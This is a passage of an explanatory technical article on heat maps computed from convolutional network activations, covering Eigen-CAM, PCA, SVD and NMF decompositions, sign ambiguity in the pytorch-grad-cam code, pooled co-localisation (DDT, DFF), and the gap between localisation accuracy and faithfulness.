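# Visual localisation maps from neural network activations: how they are made, how they compare with gradient-based saliency, and whether they explain decisions

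## What are activations, and what is a localisation map?

A localisation map is a heat map, computed from the numbers inside a neural network, that marks where something is in an image. Researchers mostly make these maps for image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and return one score for each class on a fixed list ("tabby cat", "school bus"). The scores don't include positions, but the network's inner layers keep a rough spatial layout of the picture, and a localisation map shows part of that layout. Many well-known maps, such as Grad-CAM, use gradients, which measure how fast a class score changes when numbers inside the network change. Other maps use no gradients and instead compress the network's internal numbers with linear algebra. Eigen-CAM, for example, uses their first principal component. A compressed map can closely match the main object in a picture without necessarily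 showing why the network picked its class.

### From photograph to class scores

VGG-16 is an old network, but it is a convenient example because its layout is simple and much of the research on heat maps uses it. Its input, as described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer passes a set of filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of weights, here 3 × 3 pixels, whose values are learned in training. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at some angle. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each resulting number is an activation,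 the output of one unit for this particular image. The full grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map, or channel. Later layers do the same with earlier feature maps in place of pixels, so their filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

Max-pooling between some of the layers keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 window, which halves the height and width of the grid. The number of filters grows from 64 at the start to 512 near the end. Four poolings reduce the height and width from 224 to 14, so for one photograph the last convolutional layer outputs a 14 × 14 × 512 array (height × width × channels, or h × w × c in general), which contains 100,352 numbers.

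Everything up to this point makes up the backbone. The classifier head follows, with one more pooling layer and then three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The final layer has 1,000 units, one per class, and their raw outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities. The head contains about 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters, and a map built from backbone activations alone uses none of them.

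### The activation matrix

Linear algebra works on two-dimensional tables, but an h × w × c array has three dimensions. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, flatten the array by listing the grid positions one under another. The resulting activation matrix has h·w rows and c columns, which for VGG-16 means 196 rows and 512 columns. Each row holds everything the layer computed at one position, and each column is one feature map written out as a list.

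Flattening keeps every number but discards the information about which positions are neighbours. Collins and colleagues point out that shuffling the rows would not affect the factorisation. The factorisation therefore does not favour connected regions, and any connected region in a map was already present in the activations.

### How a column of numbers becomes a picture

Any list of 196 numbers, one per position, can become a heat map, whether it is a single feature map, a weighted sum of several, or the output of a decomposition. Software arranges the list in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The enlarged map looks smooth, but its 50,176 pixels are computed from only 196 values. Some layers have even coarser grids. *CAMERAS* (2021), which proposes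 a sharper kind of gradient map, gives the example of deep activation maps a thousandth the size of the input, which is roughly a 7 × 7 grid for this photograph.

The lost resolution matters in practice. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14 × 14 map covered a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and the maps could not resolve the boundaries of individual fingers. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed late layers from the GoogLeNet classifier so that its final grid was 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7. Its localisation error (allowing five guesses at the class) fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, although it classified images slightly less accurately. They also made other changes to the network, so the finer grid is probably, but not certainly, the cause of the improvement.

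A cell also depends on more than the patch beneath it. Simonyan and Zisserman note that two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover 5 × 5 pixels and three cover 7 × 7. By the same arithmetic, with VGG-16's pooling layers included, one cell of the last convolutional layer draws on a window of 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph, although the overlay shows the cell as a small spot.

Software also rescales the values to a common range, because the highest and lowest scores vary widely between images, as *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) explains. Max normalisation divides every value by the largest one. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the smallest value, then divides by the range: (value − min) / (max − min). Both methods remove the absolute scale. If activations peak at 0.5 in one image and 50 in another, the brightest spot in both maps becomes 1.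 A weak response can therefore look as bright as a strong one, and comparing colours between images means very little.

The choice of normalisation rule also changes the picture. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, use the example of a map whose values run from −0.1 to 0.4. A cell at 0.1 becomes 0.25 under max normalisation and 0.4 under min-max. If a single cell drops to −0.6, min-max raises every cell at zero to 0.6, and the whole background looks bright. Kim and colleagues found real cases of this, in which the box covered the entire image. For one localisation method, Hide-and-Seek, the average score on a set of bird photographs was 60.6 with min-max, 65.4 with max, and 67.9 with their own rule, which cuts off the lowest values. Such gaps can be larger than the difference between two competing methods.

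Blending the colours over the photograph only displays the map. Drawing a box also requires a threshold, which discards the differences in value inside the region. Zhou and colleagues kept values above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The 20 per cent threshold is a convention. According to *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), the best threshold varies with the network and the dataset, and researchers who tune it on the true boxes overestimate how well a method would work where no such boxes exist.

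### Compressing 512 channels into a few

A layer with 512 feature maps would give 512 pictures, far too many to inspect. Dimensionality reduction replaces the many columns of the activation matrix with a few new ones that preserve as much of the matrix as possible. For example, a 2 × 2 grid with two channels might have an activation matrix with the rows (0, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0, 0). The two channels always rise together in the ratio 3 to 4, so a single column containing 0, 5, 10 and 0 can replace them. Multiplying each of these numbers by the fixed weights (0.6, 0.8) recovers the matrix exactly. The new column becomes the heat map. Real activations follow many patterns at once, so a few columns recover the matrix only approximately.

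Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of such simple tables: A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each u has one number per position, each v is a recipe with one number per channel, and the singular value σ is the strength of the pair. The u's all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the v's. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first k add up to the closest approximation to A, measured by squared error, that k simple tables can make. The toy matrix has one term, with σ₁ equal to √125, or about 11.2. The sign of a pair is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged.

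Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each row of the matrix as a point in a space with one axis per channel. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. A position's value on the map is its projection on the chosen component. Textbook PCA first subtracts each column's mean, which turns the toy list into −3.75, 1.25, 6.25, −3.75, and the components are then the v's of the centred matrix. Without centring, the first direction captures the most energy (the sum of squares) instead of the most variance, so a response that is uniform over the whole image can dominate it. Collins and colleagues describe PCA with no centring step, so a paper that reports using PCA may or may not have centred the matrix.

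Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the matrix as a product, A ≈ HW, in which neither factor contains a negative number. H has one row per position and k columns, W has k rows and one column per channel, and the user picks k in advance. The method can be used after a ReLU because no activations are negative at that point. Collins and colleagues prefer NMF because its results are easier to interpret. Its patterns can only add up, without the cancelling of positive and negative entries that occurs in principal components, so a single column of H has a fair chance of matching one thing, such as an animal's head. NMF has no general direct formula, so software improves H and W step by step, and different starting values can lead to different answers.

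SVD, PCA and NMF, applied in this way, do not use the classifier head, so their maps are class-agnostic, meaning that the map is the same whatever class one asks about. One advantage is that a map can pick out things for which the network has no class. Collins and colleagues obtained sensible maps for pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is a label in ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train their network.

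A class-specific map also uses the network's classification head. In the class activation mapping (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues, the network averages each feature map from its last convolutional layer over all positions, and a class's logit is a weighted sum of those averages. The class's map is the sum of the feature maps with the same weights, so the map's average over all positions equals the logit. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

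### What a bright region can mean

A reader may use a heat map to learn where the object is, where the network is active, or what the decision depended on. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on the purpose of such maps. It also distinguishes two questions about the decision, "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", which require different evidence.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network in which part of the image could activate filters but could not affect the output. They held at zero all the weights linking the bottom nine rows of the network's last 14 × 14 grid to the head. This created a dead zone in the bottom 54 pixel rows of a photograph, 24 per cent of its area, which had no effect on any class score. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of validation images correctly,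 against 71.5 per cent for an otherwise identical network without the restriction. The researchers then made composite images with a second animal of the same class in the dead zone and computed Grad-CAM maps. The map's norm (the square root of the summed squares) inside the zone averaged 22.7 per cent of its norm over the whole image. A map of what the decision depended on should have shown zero there, because the second animal could not affect the result.

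A map can also highlight the right object even though the model relied on something beside it. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a heat map that highlights the cat when the model used the litter box.

### Localisation accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Localisation accuracy is how well a map agrees with boxes or masks that people drew around objects. One measure, the pointing game, tests whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside the mask. Others are the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the mask, and the overlap between a predicted box and a hand-drawn one. Plausibility is how convincing the map is to people. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's output depended on, and researchers commonly test it by deleting or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them.

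Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Their argument concerns language models but also applies to visual maps. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out human labels as a test of faithfulness, because labels record what the model ought to do. A hand-drawn box around a cat is such a label, so a map's agreement with it is poor evidence about the model, even though it is good evidence of where the cat is.

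Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both localisation and faithfulness on the same networks. They trained a classifier to distinguish three types of brain tumour in MRI slices, once in the normal way and once with an added objective that pushes Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36 per cent of cases, up from 27 per cent. Of three faithfulness measures, an insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, a deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third stayed at 0.57. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and the changes were no larger than the spread between test folds, so it cannot establish that faithfulness was unchanged. It does show that one could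 not have inferred the faithfulness results from the localisation score.

Part of the reason is that a classifier may need only a piece of an object. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares a new method with three established ones on photographs of birds and pets. The new method's maps did best on the deletion and insertion tests, while Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the full object masks. According to the paper, this is because a few distinguishing parts can determine the decision without covering the whole animal.

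A model can also use more of an image than the part a viewer would circle. In the Bangla sign-language experiments, maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fitted tightly around the fingers, while the plain Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. The tight maps look better, but when the researchers kept only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, the network's confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average. They attributed the drop to the loss of surrounding context that the network used.

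A faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people do not want the model to take, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on methods. Such a map would look wrong to most viewers and score badly against bounding boxes, but it is the one that someone checking the model most needs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which the two differ. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

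## How does the first principal component become a heat map?

Eigen-CAM finds the mix of channels that carries the most activation in an image and displays that mix as a heat map. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) proposed it as a simpler alternative to Grad-CAM. It needs only one pass of the image through the network and no retraining. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, but two choices can move the brightest spot from one object to another: whether to subtract each channel's mean first, and which sign to give the result.

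### The calculation

For a photograph and VGG-16, the steps are:

1. Run the photograph through the network and save the output of the last convolutional layer.
2. Flatten this output into the activation matrix A, with 196 rows and 512 columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ.
4. Take v₁, the first column of V, which holds one weight per channel, and compute map = A·v₁.
5. Arrange the resulting 196 numbers in a 14 × 14 grid, rescale them, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

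The map is therefore a weighted sum of the 512 feature maps, like the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, but the weights come from the image's own activations instead of the classifier head. Because each image has its own weights, bright areas in two photographs can represent different mixes of channels. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the components to many images at once.

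Repeated multiplication is one way to find v₁, and it helps show what the weights mean. The method starts with equal weights for all channels and computes the map. Each channel's new weight is its activation times the map's value, summed over all positions. Channels that are active where the map is bright gain weight relative to the others, so each round shifts weight toward the group of channels that are active together most strongly and in the most places. The method then rescales the weights to length 1, computes a new map from them, and repeats until the weights stop changing. Barring a tie, they settle on v₁.

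Muhammad and Yeasin begin their derivation by writing the activations as O = WᵀI, where I is the image and W combines the weights of all the layers so far. If this were true, the activations for two images added together would equal the sum of their separate activations. This does not hold for real networks, because they also use ReLU and max-pooling, which the equation leaves out. For a single image, one can still describe the network as a matrix multiplication plus a constant, but the matrix changes from image to image.

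The equation does not affect the map, since the later steps use only the activations, but it weakens the argument that the map is meaningful. Muhammad and Yeasin argue that the first component captures the features that survive all these linear transformations. They assume that training preserves relevant features and smooths out the rest, which the decomposition cannot confirm.

Some researchers take the first column of U as the map. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) define Eigen-CAM this way in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, a study of how a network's training objective affects its heat maps. Because A·v₁ = σ₁u₁, the two definitions differ only by the factor σ₁, which disappears when the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

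Muhammad and Yeasin turned the map into a box the same way as Zhou and colleagues, but used a threshold between 5 and 15 per cent of the maximum, depending on the network, instead of 20 per cent. A lower threshold keeps more of the dim surroundings, so it can enlarge the box even if the map stays the same.

### An example with four positions

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels. Channel 1 responds to dogs and channel 2 to cats. A dog covers two positions, a cat covers one, and the last is empty, so the rows of A are (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0).

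The weights v₁ depend on AᵀA, a table with one row and one column per channel. Each entry measures how strongly two channels are active at the same positions. Here the diagonal entries are 18 and 4, the sums of each channel's squared activations. The other entries are zero because the two channels are never active at the same position. The first component is therefore v₁ = (1, 0), and the map is (3, 3, 0, 0).

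This map covers the dog exactly and accounts for 18 of the 22 units of squared activation, or 82 per cent. The cat is missing even though the network detected it, because repeated multiplication shrinks its value. With equal weights, the map is proportional to (3, 3, 2, 0). The new weights are in the ratio 18 to 4, which reduces the cat's value from 2 to 0.44, with the dog's value held at 3. One more round reduces it to about 0.1, and further rounds bring it closer to zero.

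The example so far is uncentred, like Muhammad and Yeasin's formulas. Centring subtracts the channel means, 1.5 and 0.5, so the rows become (1.5, −0.5) twice, (−1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The first component is then about (0.92, −0.38), and the map is about (1.58, 1.58, −1.96, −1.19).

Centring changes the meaning of zero from the absence of the pattern to the image's average, and the centred values contrast the dog with everything else. The cat is at the far negative end, and the empty position is also well below zero.

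The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the centred map is also only one of two possibilities. Reversing the weights to (−0.92, 0.38) changes the map to (−1.58, −1.58, 1.96, 1.19), and the cat's position is now the hottest. The software's internal arithmetic determines which map it returns.

| Version of the map | Dog | Dog | Cat | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred | 1.58 | 1.58 | −1.96 | −1.19 |
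| Centred, opposite sign | −1.58 | −1.58 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Centred, negatives set to zero, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite sign, negatives set to zero, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |

This problem does not arise with uncentred activations from a ReLU. The first component is the unit-length vector of weights v that maximises the sum of the map's squared values, vᵀAᵀAv. Each term in the expansion of this expression multiplies two weights by one entry of AᵀA. Because ReLU activations are never negative, AᵀA has no negative entries, so replacing negative weights with their absolute values cannot make the sum smaller. At least one maximising v therefore has no negative weights, and its map has no negative values.

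Software may still return the map with its sign reversed, but every value is then zero or below, so the error is obvious and changing the sign corrects it. The argument fails if the layer's output contains negative numbers, which can happen when the software reads the output before a ReLU.

### What the pytorch-grad-cam library does

Many people make Eigen-CAM maps with pytorch-grad-cam, a free software library by Jacob Gildenblat and contributors. aitlas, a toolbox for analysing satellite images, includes an adapted version of the library's projection routine. This version subtracts each channel's mean, computes the decomposition and multiplies the centred matrix by the first component. *Understanding Your YOLOv8 Model with Eigen-CAM*, a tutorial by the software company Datature, prints another adapted copy with the same centring step. A copy of the library's Eigen-CAM file on Hugging Face,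 *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /eigen_cam.py*, passes the activations directly to this routine. Eigen-CAM therefore centres the activations in these copies, unlike in the paper.

According to a comment in the code, without centring "the image returned is negative", as expected when the decomposition returns the reversed version of v₁. The code later sets all negative values to zero, so an entirely negative map would become a blank picture. Centring prevents this because the values of a centred map add up to zero, so some of them must be positive. But centring does not determine the sign, and neither does any other step in the aitlas code. Reversing the sign of an all-negative map would have prevented the blank picture without creating a new problem.

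The last two rows of the table show the code's next steps, which set negative values to zero and then rescale the map. With one sign, the map shows only the dog, while with the other it shows the cat at full brightness and the empty position at 61 per cent, although neither channel responded there.

A paper's results can therefore come from a different method from the one in its formulas. Arrighi and colleagues define Eigen-CAM without centring but report that they computed their maps with pytorch-grad-cam. If their version of the library matches these copies, their Eigen-CAM scores are for centred maps of arbitrary sign. Comparing Eigen-CAM results between papers requires checking the code as well as the equations.

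Some of the library's options can make the problem harder to see. PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the library's download page, describes one option that averages maps over several layers and a smoothing option that averages the maps for flipped, brightened and darkened copies of the image. The aitlas code computes a separate decomposition for each map and removes the map's negative values before averaging. If two maps have opposite signs, the average blends a dog map with a cat map. Another option replaces the usual sum over channels in methods such as Grad-CAM with the same projection routine, so even a class-specific map can have an arbitrary sign.

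### Rules for choosing the sign

*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) compares the map's highest and lowest values and reverses the map's sign if the lowest is further from zero. The method is for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, and it weights the activations by gradients before the decomposition. In the paper's example, a photograph of a person, the uncorrected map had strong negative values on the person and weak positive values on parts of the background. Reversing the sign put the highlight on the person.

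An uncentred matrix with no negative entries cannot normally produce mixed signs like these. Chung and Ying's formulas contain no centring step, so either their software centred the matrix or the layer's output included negative numbers.

The rule assumes that the strongest response belongs to the object of interest. This is reasonable for a small object against a dull background, since the object's few positions lie far from the average. It is less reliable when the object fills most of the frame, because the background may then lie farthest from the average. In the four-position example, the rule reverses the centred map because 1.58 is less than 1.96, and the highlight moves from the dog to the cat.

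Bro's *Sign correction in SVD and PCA* describes an older rule, published by Bro, Acar and Kolda in 2008, that chooses the direction in which most of the data vectors point. In the example, counting positions gives no answer because two fall on each side. Adding up the projections doesn't help either, because they always sum to zero after centring. Squaring them first gives larger values more weight, and the rule then chooses the side with the cat, whose total is 5.27 against 4.97 for the other side. A slightly different photograph could easily reverse this result because the margin is so narrow.

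Taking absolute values avoids the choice. An experimental function in another of the library's files, copied on Hugging Face, does this to find regions worth testing. After rescaling, the function turns the centred map into about (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so both animals appear. But everything far from the average becomes bright, whether it is the object or an unusual patch of background.

The library's current PyPI listing includes Chung and Ying's method and mentions its sign correction. It mentions no such correction for plain Eigen-CAM, which, according to the listing, has "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". The simplest remedy for plain Eigen-CAM is to skip the centring when the activations come from a ReLU and to reverse the map if it comes out negative.

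### Why the map often covers the main object

If two patterns use separate channels, the first component in the uncentred version captures the one with the larger total squared activation. Each total is roughly the number of positions the pattern covers times the square of its typical activation. The dog's total is 2 × 3² = 18 and the cat's is 1 × 2² = 4. The cat's total would exceed the dog's if its single position had an activation above 4.24, or if it covered five positions with an activation of 2, for a total of 20.

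The main object in a photograph tends to be large, and a classifier trained on photographs of objects is likely to develop channels that respond strongly to it. This can happen even when the network misclassifies the image, which is why Muhammad and Yeasin also tried the method on misclassified photographs.

Real objects also share channels, which helps the first component cover more than one object. Suppose a third channel responds to fur, with an activation of 2 on both the dog and the cat. The rows become (3, 0, 2), (3, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0), and the uncentred map is about (3.57, 3.57, 1.46, 0). The cat now appears at 41 per cent of the dog's brightness. With enough shared channels, the first component resembles a general map of the foreground.

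The same arithmetic explains the failures. Suppose grass fills 100 of the 196 positions with an activation of 1 in one channel, and an animal fills 10 positions with an activation of 3 in another. The squared activations add up to 100 for the grass and 90 for the animal, so the map shows the grass.

A channel that is active everywhere causes a different problem, because it brightens empty positions in the uncentred map. Adding a channel with a constant activation of 4 to the original dog-and-cat example changes that map to about (4.82, 4.82, 3.87, 3.67). Dividing by the maximum leaves the empty position at 76 per cent brightness. Min-max scaling sets the empty position to zero and leaves the cat at 18 per cent. Centring would remove the constant channel, which is the best argument for centring, though it would also make the sign ambiguous again.

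Chung and Ying found background failures in networks trained to label every pixel in COCO-Stuff, a collection of photographs with labels for materials such as grass and sky as well as for objects. In photographs of birds, the Eigen-CAM maps responded strongly to branches and leaves. Labelling every pixel requires good features for foliage too, so the foliage may have had the larger total. Some of these maps may instead have had the wrong sign, since plain Eigen-CAM lacks the sign correction that Chung and Ying added to their own method.

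None of these calculations uses a class. Muhammad and Yeasin's 2020 paper calls the method class-independent, but the abstract of their later paper, also titled *Eigen-CAM*, calls it "class discriminative". For the purpose of choosing a map, the earlier description is right. The map can still match the predicted class when that class is also the largest pattern in the image.

### The second component

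In the original example, the second uncentred component is (0, 1), and its map, (0, 0, 2, 0), shows the cat alone. Muhammad and Yeasin present two photographs in which the first and second components highlight support for different categories. The adapted code in Datature's tutorial lets users see later components by changing one index.

The objects separate this cleanly only if they activate separate channels. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so if every weight in the first is positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights. Its sign is therefore ambiguous even without centring.

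With the shared fur channel, the second map is about (−0.49, −0.49, 2.43, 0). It is positive where the cat pattern is stronger than the first component accounts for, and negative at the dog. If the software returns the opposite sign and sets negative values to zero, the cat disappears and rescaling raises the dog's faint 0.49 to full brightness.

Centring changes the second map again. For the original two channels, it is about (0.11, 0.11, 0.81, −1.04), which mostly separates the cat from the empty position. The second component shows whatever contrast remains after the first is removed, so it has no fixed meaning such as "the second object".

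The first map's share of the layer's squared activation is σ₁² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. In the original example, this share is 82 per cent. A map with a share of only 20 per cent would omit most of the layer's activity but look just as definite after rescaling. The projection routine in aitlas computes the singular values but does not use them, so a user who wants to know the share must add a line of code.

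### Choosing the layer

Muhammad and Yeasin use the last convolutional layer. On an early layer, the first component will mark wherever simple patterns such as edges are strongest, and gravel or leaves can easily produce more edges than a smooth-coated dog. However, early layers have much finer grids. In VGG-16, the third group of convolutional layers has a 56 × 56 grid, with 16 times as many positions as the last group's.

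Even "the last layer" can refer to more than one layer. The library's PyPI page suggests using the final block of a ResNet, another common family of classifiers, and the final feature layer of VGG. In the standard PyTorch version of VGG-16, this layer is a max-pooling layer with a 7 × 7 grid, which gives a map of 49 values. The last convolutional layer would give 196.

The best layer also depends on the network's task. Chung and Ying argue that the final layer suits image classification, which requires a summary of the whole picture, but loses detail needed for segmentation. For segmentation they favour intermediate layers, citing the design of networks such as U-Net, which carry fine-grained features forward to the output. Plain Eigen-CAM will not necessarily produce a better map from an intermediate layer, because the extra spatial detail can include background texture that may dominate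 the first component.

The PyPI page suggests averaging over several layers when the user does not know which will work best. The aitlas code rescales each layer's map before averaging, so a layer with a weak, diffuse pattern counts as much as one with a strong response to the object. Looking at each layer's map separately first is safer, and also shows whether any has the opposite sign.

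## What do other decompositions and pooled image sets reveal?

Eigen-CAM works on one image and keeps one component. Pooling many images before the decomposition shows what they have in common, and splitting the activations into several non-negative patterns can separate an object into parts. Both ideas predate Eigen-CAM. Most later variants still use a single image and change the decomposition. These new decompositions improved the match with hand-drawn boxes far more than they improved scores on tests of the model's output, in the studies that ran both kinds of test.

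### One component for a whole set of images

In co-localisation, a program receives photographs of one category, such as aeroplanes, and must draw a box around the aeroplane in each without seeing any example boxes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization*, do this with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet. Their method, DDT, needs no further training.

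N images with h × w positions each give K = N·h·w activation vectors x, with 512 numbers in each vector. DDT computes their mean, their covariance matrix and a score for every position:

- x̄ = (1/K) Σ x
- C = (1/K) Σ (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ
- p = ξ₁ᵀ(x − x̄)

Here ξ₁ is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, which is the first principal component of the centred activations pooled from all the images. Each image gets its own map of scores p, but all the images share the channel weights ξ₁ and the mean x̄. Equal scores in two images therefore mean equal amounts of the same mix of channels, which is not true of two Eigen-CAM maps.

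DDT first enlarges the map by copying the nearest value, which preserves each score's sign. It then keeps the positions with positive scores and, like Zhou and colleagues, draws a box around the largest connected region.

Zero works as the threshold because centring the scores makes zero their average over the whole set. Suppose every object position scores a, every background position scores b, and objects fill a share f of all positions. The average is fa + (1 − f)b, which always lies between b and a, so zero separates object from background whatever the object's size. The average is a fraction f of the way from b to a, so if objects fill a tenth of the pictures, the threshold is close to the background level and small variations in the background can cross it. Keeping only the largest region removes some of these errors.

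Pooling images can change which object a map highlights. As before, suppose channel 1 responds to dogs and channel 2 to cats. One image has a dog at one position and a strong response to a cat at two, so its rows are (3, 0), (0, 4), (0, 4) and (0, 0). On its own, this image gives an uncentred map of the cat, because the cat's squared activations add up to 32 and the dog's to 9. If we pool it with three images that each have the rows (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), the centred first component is about (0.82, −0.58). Dog positions then score 1.67, empty positions −0.78 and cat positions −3.09, so the positive region in the first image is now the dog.

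An image with no dog in it, scored with the same weights and mean, would have no positive values. Wei and colleagues use this to find photographs that do not belong in the set. A map centred on its own image's mean always has some positive values, so it cannot be used this way.

The sign of ξ₁ is as arbitrary here as in centred Eigen-CAM. With the opposite sign, the cats and the empty positions would be positive. Wei and colleagues treat positive scores as the common object, but their formulas contain no step that chooses the sign. Pooling reduces the problem because one choice of sign applies to the whole set, and looking at a few maps is enough to make that choice.

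### How well pooling locates the common object

Wei and colleagues count a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with a true box is more than half the total area the two cover. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs in 20 categories, DDT's box was correct in 46.9% of images, compared with 40.0% for the best earlier co-localisation method. A simpler single-image method, which adds up all the channels and keeps positions above the image's average, scored 29.5% with the same network. On VOC 2012 the three scores, in the same order, were 49.4%, 43.8% and 34.5%.

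On a third dataset, Object Discovery, where each photograph contains at most one object, the single-image method scored 83.2 and DDT scored 88.1. Pooling seems to help most when a photograph contains several objects and the map should highlight only one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling, though, because the single-image method also does not use a principal component.

DDT's accuracy varied widely between categories. It placed 80.5 per cent of the boxes correctly for cats, but only 9.4 per cent for chairs, 8.5 for bottles and 7.2 for people. The best earlier method scored 24.3 per cent for people. On six categories missing from the network's training labels, DDT averaged 69.1 per cent, against 48.3 for the best earlier method. Wei and colleagues write that it accurately found rakes and wheelchairs even though many of those photographs also showed people, but it scored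 only 30.3 per cent for rakes, compared with 68.2 for wheelchairs.

*Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, adds a map from the second-to-last layer. The method keeps only positions in the last layer's largest region that are also positive in the earlier layer's map. This raised the VOC 2007 score to 48.5 and the VOC 2012 score to 51.1, but lowered the Object Discovery score to 87.4. Both layers have the same grid, so any improvement in the outlines comes from the earlier layer's less abstract features, not extra resolution.

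The decomposition itself is cheap. For 171 photographs of aeroplanes, which gave 120,941 activation vectors, it took 5.7 seconds.

Wei and colleagues also examined the second component for a set of dog photographs. The first component covered the whole dog, while the second had opposite signs on the head and torso. A viewer therefore has to use the sign to tell these parts apart.

### Patterns that can only add up

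Collins and colleagues' Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) gives each part its own map. It stacks the activations of n images into one matrix A and applies NMF, choosing H and W to minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖A − HW‖². It then cuts each column of H into n heat maps, one per image. The matching row of W gives the pattern's direction in channel space, which Collins and colleagues treat as the centre of a cluster of activation vectors.

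The dog-and-cat image with a shared fur channel shows the advantage of NMF over principal components. Its rows were (3, 0, 2), (3, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Two uncentred principal components reproduce this matrix exactly, but a dog position becomes 3.57 times the first pattern minus 0.49 times the second, so a viewer has to subtract one pattern from the other to find the dog. NMF with k = 2 gives the patterns (3, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), which are the dog and the cat, and the maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Apart from scaling and order, this is the only exact non-negative answer. Real activations rarely allow an exact answer, so the separation is less clean.

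With k = 1, the two approaches give the same result, because the uncentred first component of ReLU activations can be written without negative numbers. For a single image, the DFF map is then the same as the uncentred Eigen-CAM map.

Collins and colleagues tested DFF on iCoseg, a collection of image sets in which people have outlined the main object. They chose five sets of 5 to 41 images each and factorised the activations of VGG-19's last convolutional layer. The table gives the percentage overlap between the region DFF marked and the outlined object. Edge refinement is a separate step that moves the region's boundary towards edges in the photograph.

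| Method | Elephants | Taj Mahal | Pyramids | Gymnast | Statue of Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF, k = 1 | 65 | 41 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| DFF, k = 1, with edge refinement | 76 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 62 |
| Best of three earlier methods | 75 | 91 | 57 | 94 | 94 |

Refinement added 9 to 13 points, so the coarse grid accounts for much of the error. Even after refinement, DFF is at least 30 points behind the best earlier method on three of the five sets. Collins and colleagues call the results comparable with the earlier methods, which is fair only for the other two sets, the elephants and the pyramids.

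Their threshold may be partly responsible. It keeps the highest quarter of each pattern's values across the whole set, whatever the object's size. If the object fills only a tenth of the total image area, a region covering a quarter of that area can score at most 40, even if it is perfectly placed.

Collins and colleagues also warn that the single pattern may be the background. In a set of similar photographs, a shared lawn or sky can easily outweigh the object, as the grass did in the single-image example.

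### How parts separate as k grows

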